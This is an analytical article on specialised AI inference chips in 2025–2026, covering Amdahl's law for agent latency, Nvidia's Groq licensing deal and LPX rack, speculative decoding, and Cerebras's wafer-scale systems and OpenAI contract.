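A stronger reason for special chips is that people or programs have to wait for the output. When a person reads an answer as it appears, speed beyond reading pace adds little. *Why we need more compute for inference*, a column on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts that pace at about six tokens a second. But reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the answer, and the user, who often does not see it, has to wait for all of it. Deloitte reports an estimate from Nvidia, which profits if people believe it, that this takes more than 100 times the computing of a simple request. If the number of tokens grows in proportion, a 500-token answer becomes 50,000 tokens. Madrona, a venture capital firm, concluded in *Five Predictions for AI in 2025* that inference-optimised chips would become more relevant.

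Agents increase the wait because their model calls come one after another and the delays add up. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, edits code and runs tests, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

Suppose an agent has to write 50,000 tokens in sequence. At 50 tokens a second, a normal speed for a GPU service, this takes about 17 minutes. At 1,000 tokens a second it takes 50 seconds, and getting the result 20 times sooner could change how the person waiting works. But agents also use tools, and if the task includes ten minutes of running tests and searching files, the faster chip cuts the total from about 27 minutes to 11. That makes the whole task only 2.5 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast chip could not make it more than 2.7 times as fast.

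The general formula is known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole task = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the model takes, and s is how many times faster the model becomes. In the example f is 62.5% and s is 20.

The result depends heavily on f, which researchers measured for real agents only later, and their figures vary widely. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model took 40% to 45% of the time on software tasks. Tools and start-up, such as preparing an isolated environment for the agent, took the rest. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took 71% to 98% of the time across several benchmarks, mostly on decode. *JS²* (2026) gives 60% to 72% for web search and 99.87% for MBPP, a set of short programming exercises that take almost no time to run. The table applies the formula to these shares, assuming that all of the model's time shrinks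 twentyfold.

| Measurements | Work | Model's share of the time | Speed-up of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentCgroup* | Software tasks, with start-up | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 times |
| *JS²* | Web search | 60–72% | 2.3–3.1 times |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | Several benchmarks | 71–98% | 3.1–14 times |
| *JS²* | Short programming exercises | 99.87% | about 20 times |

These speed-ups are upper limits, because part of the response time goes to prefill or waiting in a queue. According to *JS²*, queueing replaces decode as the main delay when many requests arrive together, and a provider can shorten queues by adding machines of any kind.

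Fast chips help most with short exercises, and real projects contain slower steps. *TraceLab* (2026), which uses records of people working with coding agents, puts the average tool call at 16.8 seconds. With Anthropic's Claude, 70% of calls took less than a second, while the 4.9% that lasted over a minute made up 92% of all tool time. So at most steps the person is waiting for the model, but a few long commands can take up much of the total time. In *AgentCgroup*, software tests took up the largest share of the time that agents spent running commands. A company whose agents spend most of their time on tests might gain more from faster tests than from faster inference. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports a similar result for ten applications, in which most of the time went to things other than the model.

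A company can also shorten the wait by splitting the work. If the 50,000 tokens divide into five independent parts, five copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second, finish in 200 seconds on ordinary GPUs. The case for special chips is strongest when the steps must come in order and someone is waiting for the result. Stratechery argued in May 2026 that the need for speed in coding was temporary, because agents would increasingly work with no one waiting. It expected speed to remain valuable in voice assistants and similar products, where people notice a delay.

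### The sceptics in 2025

Sceptics accepted most of these trends but expected GPUs to benefit from them. In March, SemiAnalysis described a "Reasoning Token Explosion" in an article about how Nvidia's next systems would serve it (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). More reasoning means more tokens, which favours GPUs that serve many users at once. Specialised chips had to command higher prices to make up for the tenfold gap in tokens per dollar that Patel and Nishball had calculated in 2024, and in 2025 it was not clear that many customers would pay them.

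Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, saw Nvidia as "still far ahead" in August 2025, according to the notes to *Dylan Patel* (Patel, Price-Wright and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from the venture firm a16z. He argued that rivals could not win simply by copying Nvidia. The episode also covered how custom chips from Google, Amazon and Meta could reshape the market, so someone could doubt the start-ups and still expect large companies to succeed with in-house designs.

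GPUs are also flexible, and their software is mature. Gradient Flow's *Specialized Hardware for AI* argued in 2023 that most teams would rather train and run their models on the same hardware than spend engineering time adapting a model to a different chip. Deloitte extended the argument to reasoning models. Developers now use methods that mix training and inference to improve models after the initial training, and Deloitte thought large GPUs with HBM were still the best chips for this work. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this view. A start-up's chip also has to compete with later GPUs than the ones it was designed to beat. In Nvidia's predictions for 2025, Ian Buck, who runs its data-centre computing business, expected new hardware and better software to cut the total cost of inference by a factor of five or more.

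Models also change faster than chips do. Ma and Patterson name mixture of experts and reasoning among the recent trends that make inference harder. A designer who fixed a chip's memory size before these trends could find it too small by the time the chip reached customers, as Groq and Cerebras both did when language models outgrew their chips. Supporters of specialised chips answer that the workload is now stable. a16z's *How to win the largest market in AI* argues that the more important and stable a workload is, the more sense it makes to build hardware for it. In 2026 *Partnering with Etched*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the chip start-up Etched, described inference-specific systems as "consensus" and recalled that the same bet had been "deeply contrarian" in 2022. Investors in a chip company have a stake in this question, and the Transformer has been stable for longer than model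 sizes or the way providers serve models.

Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025 ended SemiAnalysis's own scepticism. Xie and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that until about six months earlier they had thought the weaknesses of Cerebras's wafer too hard to cover up. They also wrote that the industry had overlooked speed in favour of total throughput. They gave two reasons for changing their minds, both about demand rather than the cost of a token. Nvidia had seen at least $20 billion of value in Groq, and developers, including their own engineers, had begun to choose faster models over smarter ones once the models were good enough.

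### What should be visible by the end of 2026

If Ross and Dean were right about design, OpenAI and Anthropic should by now have chip projects with manufacturing partners and delivery dates, and perhaps first chips in use. Dean expected large numbers of these chips only in 2027, so the forecast could still be right if a leading AI company ran mostly on Nvidia's chips in December 2026. Even if the forecast came entirely true, it would involve only a handful of companies.

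SambaNova's much stronger prediction would be right only if many companies outside the AI industry owned machines from SambaNova, Groq, Cerebras or similar suppliers, and Nvidia's market share had fallen. Revenue figures alone cannot show this, because Deloitte's $50 billion could come almost entirely from a few cloud companies equipping their own data centres, and one very large customer could raise a start-up's sales as much as a thousand small ones. The test is how many separate companies have bought machines and still use them. If the sceptics were right, most companies that bought AI hardware would have chosen GPUs.

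Renting could spread much faster, since a customer needs only an account with a provider. Cerebras' *Why the AI race shifted to speed* predicted that in 2026 developers would use coding agents running about ten times as fast as in 2025. Cerebras sells fast inference, but anyone can check the prediction by measuring the speed of the services on offer. If the prediction was right, several providers should sell faster output at a higher price, and customers should keep paying for it after a trial. A fast service may not use specialised chips, however, because a provider can also speed up a GPU by giving it fewer users.

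## December 2025 to August 2026: Nvidia pairs Groq's chips with its GPUs

### The deal of 24 December 2025

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia, which it had competed with for nine years. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still offer the technology to others. Jonathan Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other employees moved to Nvidia. Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service running. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) confirmed press reports that the deal was worth about $20 billion, and added that Groq's shareholders would receive large payouts even though no shares changed hands.

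Nvidia hired most of Groq's team, so the deal worked almost like an acquisition. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia did not buy the company because a purchase could have gone to antitrust review, and regulators would probably have blocked it given Nvidia's market share. A licence also spared Nvidia the long wait for an acquisition to close. Less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced a rack built on Groq's chip.

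US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia in March that it had acquired Groq "in all but name". They pointed to a federal rule that lets antitrust agencies judge a transaction by its substance if the parties arranged it to avoid notifying the agencies. They also argued that the licence is now worth much less to anyone else, because the engineers who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia. They said the deal had already removed a supplier from the market. OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips for some of its inference, and those talks ended after the announcement.

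Some former Groq engineers objected too, and sued the board over the deal, accusing it of keeping billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

The heads of two other start-ups that sell inference chips took the deal as proof that they had been right. Sid Sheth, chief executive of d-Matrix, told Goldman (2026), in *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups*, that the market had finally recognised their approach. Andrew Feldman, who runs Cerebras, wrote that the belief that GPUs were all anyone needed for AI had protected Nvidia from start-ups, and that the deal had ended that belief. Matt Murphy, a partner at the venture firm Menlo Ventures, found it hard to tell which start-ups had something significant and which were just benefiting from the sector's general rise.

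The deal was stronger evidence for specialised inference chips than a start-up's forecast, because Nvidia had the most to gain from the view that GPUs were enough. The $20 billion price is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia made a net profit of $31.9 billion in the quarter that ended two months before the deal, so the price was less than two months' profit. Nvidia could have paid that much to remove a competitor even if it expected fast chips to remain a niche. Its later use of the technology is better evidence. Nvidia designed a rack of Groq chips to work beside a rack of GPUs, rather than selling Groq's system as a replacement for GPUs, which would have run into the high cost per token that SemiAnalysis had calculated in 2024.

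### The Groq 3 chip and the LPX rack

Groq had designed the chip before the deal, without Nvidia's involvement. Each Groq 3 has 500 MB of SRAM, about twice as much as Groq's first chip, and reads it at 150 TB/s. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and reads it at 22 TB/s, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). The Groq chip reads its memory about seven times as fast as the GPU but has less than a five-hundredth as much memory.

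Nvidia sells the chips in a rack called Groq 3 LPX, which holds 256 of them in 32 trays of eight. Nvidia lists 128 GB of SRAM per rack with a combined bandwidth of 40,000 TB/s, plus 12 TB of ordinary DRAM. The GPU rack beside it, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 20.7 TB of HBM.

Large models need many LPX racks. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each:

1,000 GB ÷ 128 GB per rack ≈ 7.8, so 8 racks

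The eight LPX racks contain 2,048 chips, and the weights leave 24 GB of their memory for everything else. Four Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights, and a single NVL72 could hold 20 copies. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the number of LPX racks from eight to four.

Patel and colleagues see a supply advantage in Groq 3, because Nvidia can produce LPX racks without giving up any GPUs. Most leading AI chips now depend on the 3-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which cannot meet demand. Samsung manufactures Groq 3 on its 4-nanometre process, which gives Nvidia a source of capacity that its competitors are not using. Groq 3 also uses no HBM, which is scarce.

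This advantage is limited because customers who want to run the largest models also need Rubin GPUs, which use both of the scarce inputs. The advantage may also be short-lived, because Patel and colleagues expect TSMC to make a later generation, the LP40, on its 3-nanometre process with advanced packaging.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Nvidia's use of Groq's chips extends separated inference, a method that providers already use with GPUs alone, in which one group of machines does prefill and another does decode. Scheduling software sends a new prompt to a prefill machine, which processes it in one pass, builds the KV cache and copies the cache to a decode machine. The decode machine adds the request to its batch and generates the answer token by token. Long prompts no longer interrupt other users' answers, and the provider can choose the number and type of machines for each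 phase.

The drawback of this method is the time it takes to copy the cache. For Llama 3 70B, the cache for 128,000 tokens of text takes up 43 GB. Rubin GPUs have network connections of up to 1,600 gigabits a second, or 200 GB/s, so one GPU needs about 0.2 seconds to send it. The user waits for this once per request, not for every token. According to Design & Reuse, Ian Buck of Nvidia said that with this method Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, produced two to four times as many tokens on workloads like Llama.

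Nvidia first planned a specialised chip for prefill. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a GPU for processing long prompts. The chip was to have 128 GB of GDDR7, a cheaper and slower memory than HBM, because prefill depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth. Buck said that $100 million spent on CPX racks could bring a provider as much as $5 billion in revenue. Nvidia planned to release the chip by the end of 2026, but when it launched LPX in March, a spokesperson told CRN that the company was now focusing on using LPX to speed up decode.

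StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) describes CPX as offering little that an ordinary Rubin GPU could not. A cheaper prefill chip would have lowered a provider's costs, whereas an SRAM-based decode chip lets the provider sell speeds that are hard to reach with GPUs.

### Splitting each layer between two kinds of chip

If a model is small enough, LPX can hold both its weights and its KV cache and do all of decode. For larger models, Nvidia splits decode by running the attention part of each Transformer layer on the GPUs and the feed-forward part on Groq's chips. Attention uses information from earlier tokens, which is stored in the KV cache. The feed-forward part then transforms each token separately, using only the model's weights. Mixture-of-experts models divide this feed-forward part into experts.

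Attention needs a lot of memory, because every user has a separate cache that grows with the text. The feed-forward weights stay the same size however long the text is, and a compiler can schedule the work on them in advance, which suits Groq's design. Moving them off the GPUs also frees HBM for more users' caches. With more users, each expert receives more tokens at a time, so the chips that hold the experts are busier.

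This solves the problem that Groq had in 2023, when the weights of one model left little room for users' caches. It does not greatly reduce the number of chips needed, because the feed-forward part contains nearly all the weights. StorageReview counted the weights in popular open models and found that the feed-forward part made up 95% to 99% of each model's size. The table uses its counts, rounded up to whole racks. The figures are minimums, because the chips also need memory for instructions and intermediate results.

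| Model | Feed-forward weights | Bytes per weight | Size | LPX racks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 115 billion | 0.5 | 57 GB | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 225 billion | 1 | 225 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,020 billion | 0.5 | 510 GB | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 669 billion | 1 | 669 GB | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,020 billion | 1 | 1,020 GB | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 738 billion | 2 | 1,476 GB | 12 |

The chips have to cooperate on every token. In DeepSeek R1, which has 61 layers, one token would pass through the system like this:

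1. The GPU that holds the user's cache runs attention for the first layer. The result is a list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token at this point, about 14 KB at two bytes each.
2. The GPU sends the list to the Groq chips that store the layer's feed-forward weights. The first three layers have one ordinary feed-forward block each. In the other 58, a router first picks a few of the layer's 256 experts, and the list goes only to the chips that store those.
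3. Those chips multiply the list by the weights, which they read from SRAM. Each expert has 44 million weights.
4. The chips send their results back to the same GPU, which adds them together and starts on the next layer.
5. After the last layer, the GPU works out how likely each possible next token is, chooses one, and begins again with the first layer.

A Groq chip needs only 0.3 microseconds to read one expert from SRAM. The trips between the racks take longer. Each token makes two trips per layer, or 122 in total, and each must finish before the next can start. Even if all the chips computed instantly, the trips would limit the speed for one user:

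tokens per second ≤ 1 ÷ (2 × number of layers × time per trip)

The limit is about 4,100 tokens a second at 2 microseconds per trip, 1,600 at 5 microseconds and 820 at 10 microseconds. A faster cable would hardly help, because sending 14 KB at 200 GB/s takes less than a tenth of a microsecond. Starting each message and passing it through the equipment in between, including an Ethernet switch and a chip that converts Groq's signals to Ethernet, takes most of the time.

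Patel and colleagues describe a way to use the waiting time. The provider splits users into groups, and the GPUs run attention for one group while the Groq chips work on another group's tokens. This keeps both kinds of chip busy and raises throughput, but each token still has to make all 122 trips.

The same problem arises inside the LPX rack, where many chips share the work of each layer. Nvidia divides the time for each exchange into the delay before the first bit arrives and the time to move the data. Groq's chips exchange data in 320-byte pieces, which one link can carry in about 23 nanoseconds. A start-up delay of one microsecond, the figure Erdil took from Nvidia's GPU software, would be more than 40 times as long. Groq's compiler avoids most of that delay by scheduling the exchanges in advance. Each chip also sends a piece as soon as that piece is ready, without waiting for the rest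 of the calculation.

When texts are long, GPU memory again limits speed. One Rubin GPU would need about 2 milliseconds per token to read the 43 GB cache in the Llama example, which limits that user to about 500 tokens a second however fast the Groq chips are. The provider can raise this limit by splitting the cache across several GPUs.

### Drafting on the fast chips

LPX can also speed up a large model without holding any of its weights. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. LPX can run the draft model while the large model stays on the GPUs. Checking several tokens takes the large model hardly longer than producing one, because it can process them at the same time, as in prefill. It accepts the guesses up to the first mistake and replaces the wrong token with the correct one, so the answer is as good as if the large model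 had generated all of it.

The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If the large model accepts each guess with probability p, and the draft model makes k guesses at a time, one round produces on average

1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ tokens

With four guesses and a probability of one half, this comes to 1.94 tokens per round, within the usual range of 1.5 to 2 that Patel and colleagues report.

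Suppose the large model needs 5 milliseconds for each step on GPUs, which gives 200 tokens a second on its own. If the draft model also runs on GPUs and needs 1 millisecond per guess, a round takes 9 milliseconds and the speed rises only to about 215 tokens a second. If Groq chips make each guess in 0.3 milliseconds, a round takes 6.2 milliseconds and the speed reaches about 310. Even instant guesses would give only about 390, because the large model would still need 5 milliseconds to check them.

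This arrangement needs far fewer Groq chips than splitting every layer. A draft model takes up tens of gigabytes, so it can fit in one LPX rack, although it also needs its own KV cache. Only the guesses and corrections cross between the racks, once per round, so communication delays matter much less. However, the speed-up is smaller, and it can disappear if the draft model guesses badly.

### Results since production began

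Nvidia announced on 24 August 2026 that LPX was in full production, and published the first test by an outside firm. Artificial Analysis ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, on an LPX system in one of Nvidia's data centres. One user received a median of 3,382 tokens a second with 10,000 tokens of text and 3,431 with 100,000, so the longer text did not slow the system down. Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative.

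Nvidia's own test on coding questions gave a median of 4,767 tokens a second, with a fifth of the answers above 5,520. Hardware that follows a fixed schedule should not vary this much in speed from one task to another. The spread probably comes from speculative decoding, which is faster on text that is easier to guess.

| Model and text length | Speed for one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
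| Gemma 4 31B, 100,000 tokens | 3,431 tokens/s | Measured by Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B, 10,000 tokens | 3,382 tokens/s | Measured by Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B, coding questions | 4,767 tokens/s | Measured by Nvidia |
| Model with a trillion weights | 500 tokens/s | Projected by Nvidia |
| Model with over a trillion weights, 400,000 tokens | 400 tokens/s | Projected by Nvidia |

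The measured speeds are for a small model, Gemma 4 31B, which fills less than half of one LPX rack's SRAM even at two bytes per weight. Nvidia attributes the model's steady speed to that SRAM. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well GPUs and Groq chips exchange tokens layer by layer, as Nvidia proposes for the largest models. The speed for one user also doesn't show how many users the rack can serve at once, so it can't be used to work out the cost per token.

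Nvidia's best-known claim is that, for those large models, LPX and Vera Rubin together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its GB200 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell GPUs, when each user receives 400 tokens a second. Nvidia labels the figure a projection on its product page, and bases a further claim of ten times the revenue on estimated prices. Part of the gain comes from replacing Blackwell with Rubin, which a provider could do without buying any Groq chips. The comparison also uses a speed at which GPUs can serve few users at once, and the advantage would be far smaller at ordinary speeds.

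Wheatley (2026) reports in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that Nvidia expects agents to finish tasks in minutes instead of hours. By Amdahl's law, faster inference can cut a one-hour task to under six minutes only if the model accounts for more than 90% of the time. Some agents that researchers have measured meet this condition, but those working on software tasks in *AgentCgroup* do not.

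### Who has ordered LPX

Nvidia did not aim LPX at ordinary companies. When CRN asked in March whether server makers would sell it, Buck said Nvidia was working directly with developers of trillion-weight models. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI hardware, was the first customer to commit. It will offer LPX through its existing service, and its technology chief said in Nvidia's press release that developers would not have to switch to new software. This removes one of the sceptics' objections for customers who rent, since Nvidia and Nebius do the work of adapting models to an unfamiliar chip.

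The second named customer is Groq, whose engineers designed the chip in Nvidia's LPX rack. In August Groq announced that it would install LPX and Vera Rubin racks in its cloud, with Dell's help, for the more than six million developers who have used its service.

OpenAI may be a much larger buyer. Wccftech's *OpenAI is set to be the biggest customer* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had agreed to become one of the largest customers for the new processor. OpenAI has also agreed to take 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia, which Wccftech thinks will likely come from the Groq-based system. Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has confirmed this, and Nvidia's account of the August launch does not mention OpenAI. It names SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, but SpaceXAI is adopting Nvidia's Vera processors and CoreWeave is adopting its networking equipment.

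## 2026: Cerebras wins large customers for wafer-sized chips

In December 2025, the same month Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, OpenAI signed a contract for 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, the other leading maker of SRAM-based chips. Over the following year Cerebras floated on the stock market and signed Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft as customers. It still depends on OpenAI for most of its future orders. It now earns more from renting out its machines than from selling them, partly because a large model needs dozens of its chips.

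### One processor from a whole wafer

The current chip, the WSE-3, is a square of silicon about 21.5 cm on each side. The flotation prospectus (Cerebras, 2026) lists 900,000 processor cores and 44 GB of SRAM, which the cores read at 21,000 TB/s. TSMC makes the chip on its 5-nanometre process by printing the same pattern 84 times in a 12-by-7 grid, with wires joining each copy to its neighbours. Half of the area is memory and half is cores, so every core has memory right beside it.

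Every wafer has defects. A maker of ordinary chips throws away the defective ones, but Cerebras would have to throw away the whole wafer. It therefore prints 970,000 small cores on each wafer, though it needs only 900,000, and routes data around the broken ones. According to Xie and colleagues, this requires a special set of masks, the stencils that define the wiring, for the upper layers of each batch. Nearly all the wafers are usable.

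TSMC charges about $20,000 for a wafer, but Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a complete CS-3 system and its companion server cost about $450,000, up from $350,000 before memory prices rose. The system has to deliver 25 kilowatts to a single chip, and the custom power modules cost nearly as much as TSMC charges for the wafer. The CS-3 also needs almost three times as much coolant per kilowatt as Nvidia's racks, and the coolant has to be at about 21°C, whereas Nvidia's racks can use coolant at 45°C. A company installing CS-3s may therefore need larger pumps and chillers than a room built for GPUs has.

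Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations a second for its WSE-3 chip, but that figure assumes seven out of eight numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. Xie and colleagues put the rate without that assumption at 15.6 quadrillion, or 0.74 operations for every byte the chip can read. Decode needs two operations for each weight, so at one byte per weight the WSE-3 spends longer on arithmetic than on reading, even for a single user. Large batches greatly cut the cost of a token on GPUs but save almost nothing on a wafer.

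The wafer is also poorly suited to prefill, which is mostly arithmetic. A single Rubin GPU does 35 quadrillion operations a second, more than twice as many as the whole wafer, although at lower precision.

### Why large models must be split by layers

The WSE-3's main weakness is its connection to other chips, which carries only 150 GB/s. A Blackwell GPU exchanges data with neighbouring GPUs at 900 GB/s, and the much smaller Groq 3 chip connects to other chips at about 1,200 GB/s. The WSE-3's cores could read all 44 GB of the wafer's memory in 2 microseconds, but refilling that memory from outside would take 0.29 seconds.

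The limit comes from the way TSMC prints the wafer. The wires at the right-hand edge of each copy of the pattern have to meet those at the left-hand edge of the next, so all 84 copies must be identical. The circuits for fast outside connections work only at the edge of the wafer, but if Cerebras adds them to the pattern, they appear in every copy. In a grid of 12 by 7, only 34 copies touch the edge. The other 50 would contain unusable connection circuits, which would take up space that cores and memory could use and force data on the wafer to go around them.

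Cerebras could in theory print a different pattern at the edge, but Xie and colleagues consider this unworkable because TSMC would have to swap masks partway through printing a wafer and still line up every wire.

The connection is too slow for Cerebras to load weights from elsewhere when needed, or to split each layer across several wafers, which would have to exchange partial results too often. Cerebras therefore puts a different set of whole layers on each wafer, so only the intermediate result for each token travels between wafers. For DeepSeek R1 this result is 14 KB, which takes 0.1 microseconds to send at 150 GB/s.

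The delay of the network matters more than the amount of data. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, put it at 5 microseconds for the CS-3. The total depends on how Cerebras divides the model:

- If a model takes up 20 wafers and each holds whole layers, a token makes 20 trips, which take 100 microseconds. The trips alone would allow 10,000 tokens a second.
- If the wafers shared every layer of a 61-layer model and exchanged data twice per layer, a token would need 122 trips, or 610 microseconds. The limit would be about 1,600 tokens a second.

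Splitting by layers also has a drawback, because the wafers work in turn. If one person uses a 20-wafer system, 19 wafers are idle at any moment. To keep them all busy, Cerebras has to process at least 20 groups of requests at once, and each group needs its own KV cache in the same SRAM as the weights. Xie and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the wafer's purpose of serving a few users very fast.

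### How many wafers one model needs

DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models of 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they need:

1.6 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 800 GB

800 GB ÷ 44 GB per wafer ≈ 18.2 wafers

The weights alone take up more than 18 wafers. Xie and colleagues estimated in August that the model needs at least about 20 systems to handle its full context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Twenty wafers leave 80 GB for users' KV caches, and 40 leave 960 GB, or almost 4 GB per request. This is enough only because DeepSeek compresses its cache heavily. Llama 3 70B, a much smaller but older model, needs 43 GB of cache for a single user with 128,000 tokens.

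Xie and colleagues put the cost of the larger installation at over $20 million and its power draw at 1 megawatt. A buyer would probably pay more. At $450,000 per system, the parts for 40 systems cost $18 million. Cerebras had a gross margin of 41% on hardware in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Reports Q1 2026 Revenue of $193.4 Million* (2026). At that margin, the 40 systems would sell for about $30 million.

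GPUs offer far more memory for the money. In May, Xie and colleagues calculated that the price of 24 CS-3s would buy five of Nvidia's GB300 racks. The CS-3s would have about 1 TB of memory in total, and the racks 100 TB of HBM. The extra memory lets a provider store the caches of many more users, although each user gets slower answers.

Long texts make the problem worse. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The median request had about 96,000 tokens, and almost half had more than 128,000, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May. Cerebras designs its service for an average of 64,000. Xie and colleagues think this average is low because the service rejects requests above its limit.

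For a long time Cerebras's public service offered only fairly small models. In May the largest one in regular use had 120 billion weights, and the service had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular open models of 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI released in February, also has 120 billion weights and writes up to 2,000 tokens a second on Cerebras's chips. OpenAI trained it on the output of a model more than ten times its size. Xie and colleagues expected fewer than 1,000 tokens a second for a model with over a trillion weights and texts of up to a million tokens.

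Cerebras has since run larger models. It ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at a measured 981 tokens a second. Xie and colleagues consider 100 tokens a second realistic for Blackwell GPUs with a reasonable number of users. If K2.6 is as large as its predecessor K2.5, its weights fill 12 wafers at half a byte per weight. Cerebras also runs GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to limit that model to 256,000 tokens of text on the wafers, instead of its full million, to save memory.

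Cerebras's wafers can serve the largest models quickly, but only in installations that cost tens of millions of dollars. A company that wants one of these models for its own staff would have to keep 256 requests running at all times to use such a system fully.

### The CS-4 and the end of SRAM shrinkage

In August 2026 Cerebras introduced the CS-4, which uses the same WSE-3 chip as the CS-3 at twice the clock speed. The faster clock doubles memory bandwidth to about 43,000 TB/s and external bandwidth to 300 GB/s. Network delay falls to 3 microseconds, or 2 if Cerebras connects two wafers directly. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens a second per user on leading models, compared with 2,000 for the CS-3. These estimates may be optimistic, because the speed on Kimi K2.6 was only half their figure for the CS-3.

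The CS-4's extra speed takes nearly twice the power. A CS-4 rack holds three wafers and draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 per wafer, so it produces hardly more tokens per unit of electricity than the CS-3. The main gain is in equipment cost. The CS-4 has fewer components and is easier to assemble, and Xie and colleagues think a wafer with its surrounding parts will cost about the same as before, which would give the owner almost twice the output for the same purchase price.

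Each wafer still has 44 GB of memory, so a large model needs as many wafers as before. Cerebras cannot easily add more, because TSMC's newer processes no longer make SRAM smaller.

| Chip | TSMC process | SRAM |
|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 16 nm | 18 GB |
| WSE-2 | 7 nm | 40 GB |
| WSE-3 | 5 nm | 44 GB |

Cerebras's move from 7 to 5 nanometres added only 10% more SRAM, while the number of transistors for arithmetic and control grew by about 50%. In the most common version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, an SRAM cell is the same size as at 5 nanometres, and Xie and colleagues expect no improvement at 2 nanometres either. To fit more memory on a later wafer, Cerebras would have to give up some cores.

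Groq's designers can stack more SRAM on top of their chips, and Nvidia plans to do this in a later generation. Cerebras is exploring similar stacking at the scale of whole wafers. It has shown a concept that places a DRAM wafer on top of the first wafer, and it is working with Ranovus on a wafer of optical connections that would carry data out through the top of the chip instead of the edges. Xie and colleagues doubt that these will be ready soon, because nobody has bonded two wafers when one of them is a single working chip, and optical parts tolerate heat badly.

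Cerebras can also leave part of the work to chips with more memory. The CS-4 has a replaceable network module that makes it easier to connect to other companies' machines, and in August Cerebras was working with AMD and Amazon on combined systems. On 1 December it announced a partnership with Nvidia. According to NVIDIA (2026), GB300 racks will do the prefill and CS-3 systems will do the decode, a split that Nvidia already offers with Groq's chips. Cerebras will offer the combination in its own cloud before the end of the year, and installation has begun in some customers' data centres. The plans for 2027 add Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and the CS-4 and CS-5.

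With this arrangement, the wafers no longer run prefill, but they still store all the weights, plus the caches during decode. Each cache must also travel over the slow connection. A 4 GB cache takes about 27 milliseconds to reach a CS-3, and the 43 GB cache in the Llama example would take 0.29 seconds. To free more SRAM, Cerebras would have to run attention and store its caches on the other chips as well, which it says the CS-4 supports.

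Nvidia's motives are less clear, since it also sells Groq's chips for decode. Prior (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that Nvidia would rather supply half of an agent's inference than lose all of it to a rival.

### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI committed to 750 megawatts of computing, which Cerebras will install in stages from 2026 to 2028. OpenAI will use each stage for three or four years and can extend this to five. It also has an option on another 1,250 megawatts, for a total of 2 gigawatts. When the companies announced the deal in January, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported a value of more than $10 billion. The prospectus gives a value of more than $20 billion. At the end of 2025 Cerebras had $24.6 billion of signed but undelivered orders, essentially all of them from OpenAI.

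If all 750 megawatts went to the wafers, it would power 30,000 CS-3 systems, or about 17,000 wafers in CS-4 racks. Xie and colleagues estimate that by 2028 Cerebras will have to ship about ten times as many servers as it has shipped in its entire history.

OpenAI is buying computing capacity measured in megawatts, so the CS-4 may greatly improve the deal for Cerebras. At $20 billion, the contract is worth about $27 million per megawatt. One megawatt can run 40 CS-3s, whose parts cost about $18 million, or 23 wafers in CS-4 racks, whose parts cost about $10 million. These estimates leave out power for cooling and networks and assume that Cerebras is free to choose which system it installs.

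OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest. Cerebras has to repay the loan over three years, starting once it has delivered the first 250 megawatts. It can pay in computing capacity or hardware instead of cash, and OpenAI then waives the interest.

Finally, OpenAI received warrants, rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for 33.4 million Cerebras shares. The price is $0.00001 per share, so the shares are practically free. OpenAI earns them in three parts:

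1. It received the right to 4.5 million shares when it paid out the loan in January 2026.
2. It gets 5.6 million more when Cerebras reaches a market value of $40 billion or OpenAI's payments reach a set amount, whichever comes first.
3. It gets the remaining 23.4 million as Cerebras delivers capacity. Some of these depend on OpenAI using its option to expand the deal.

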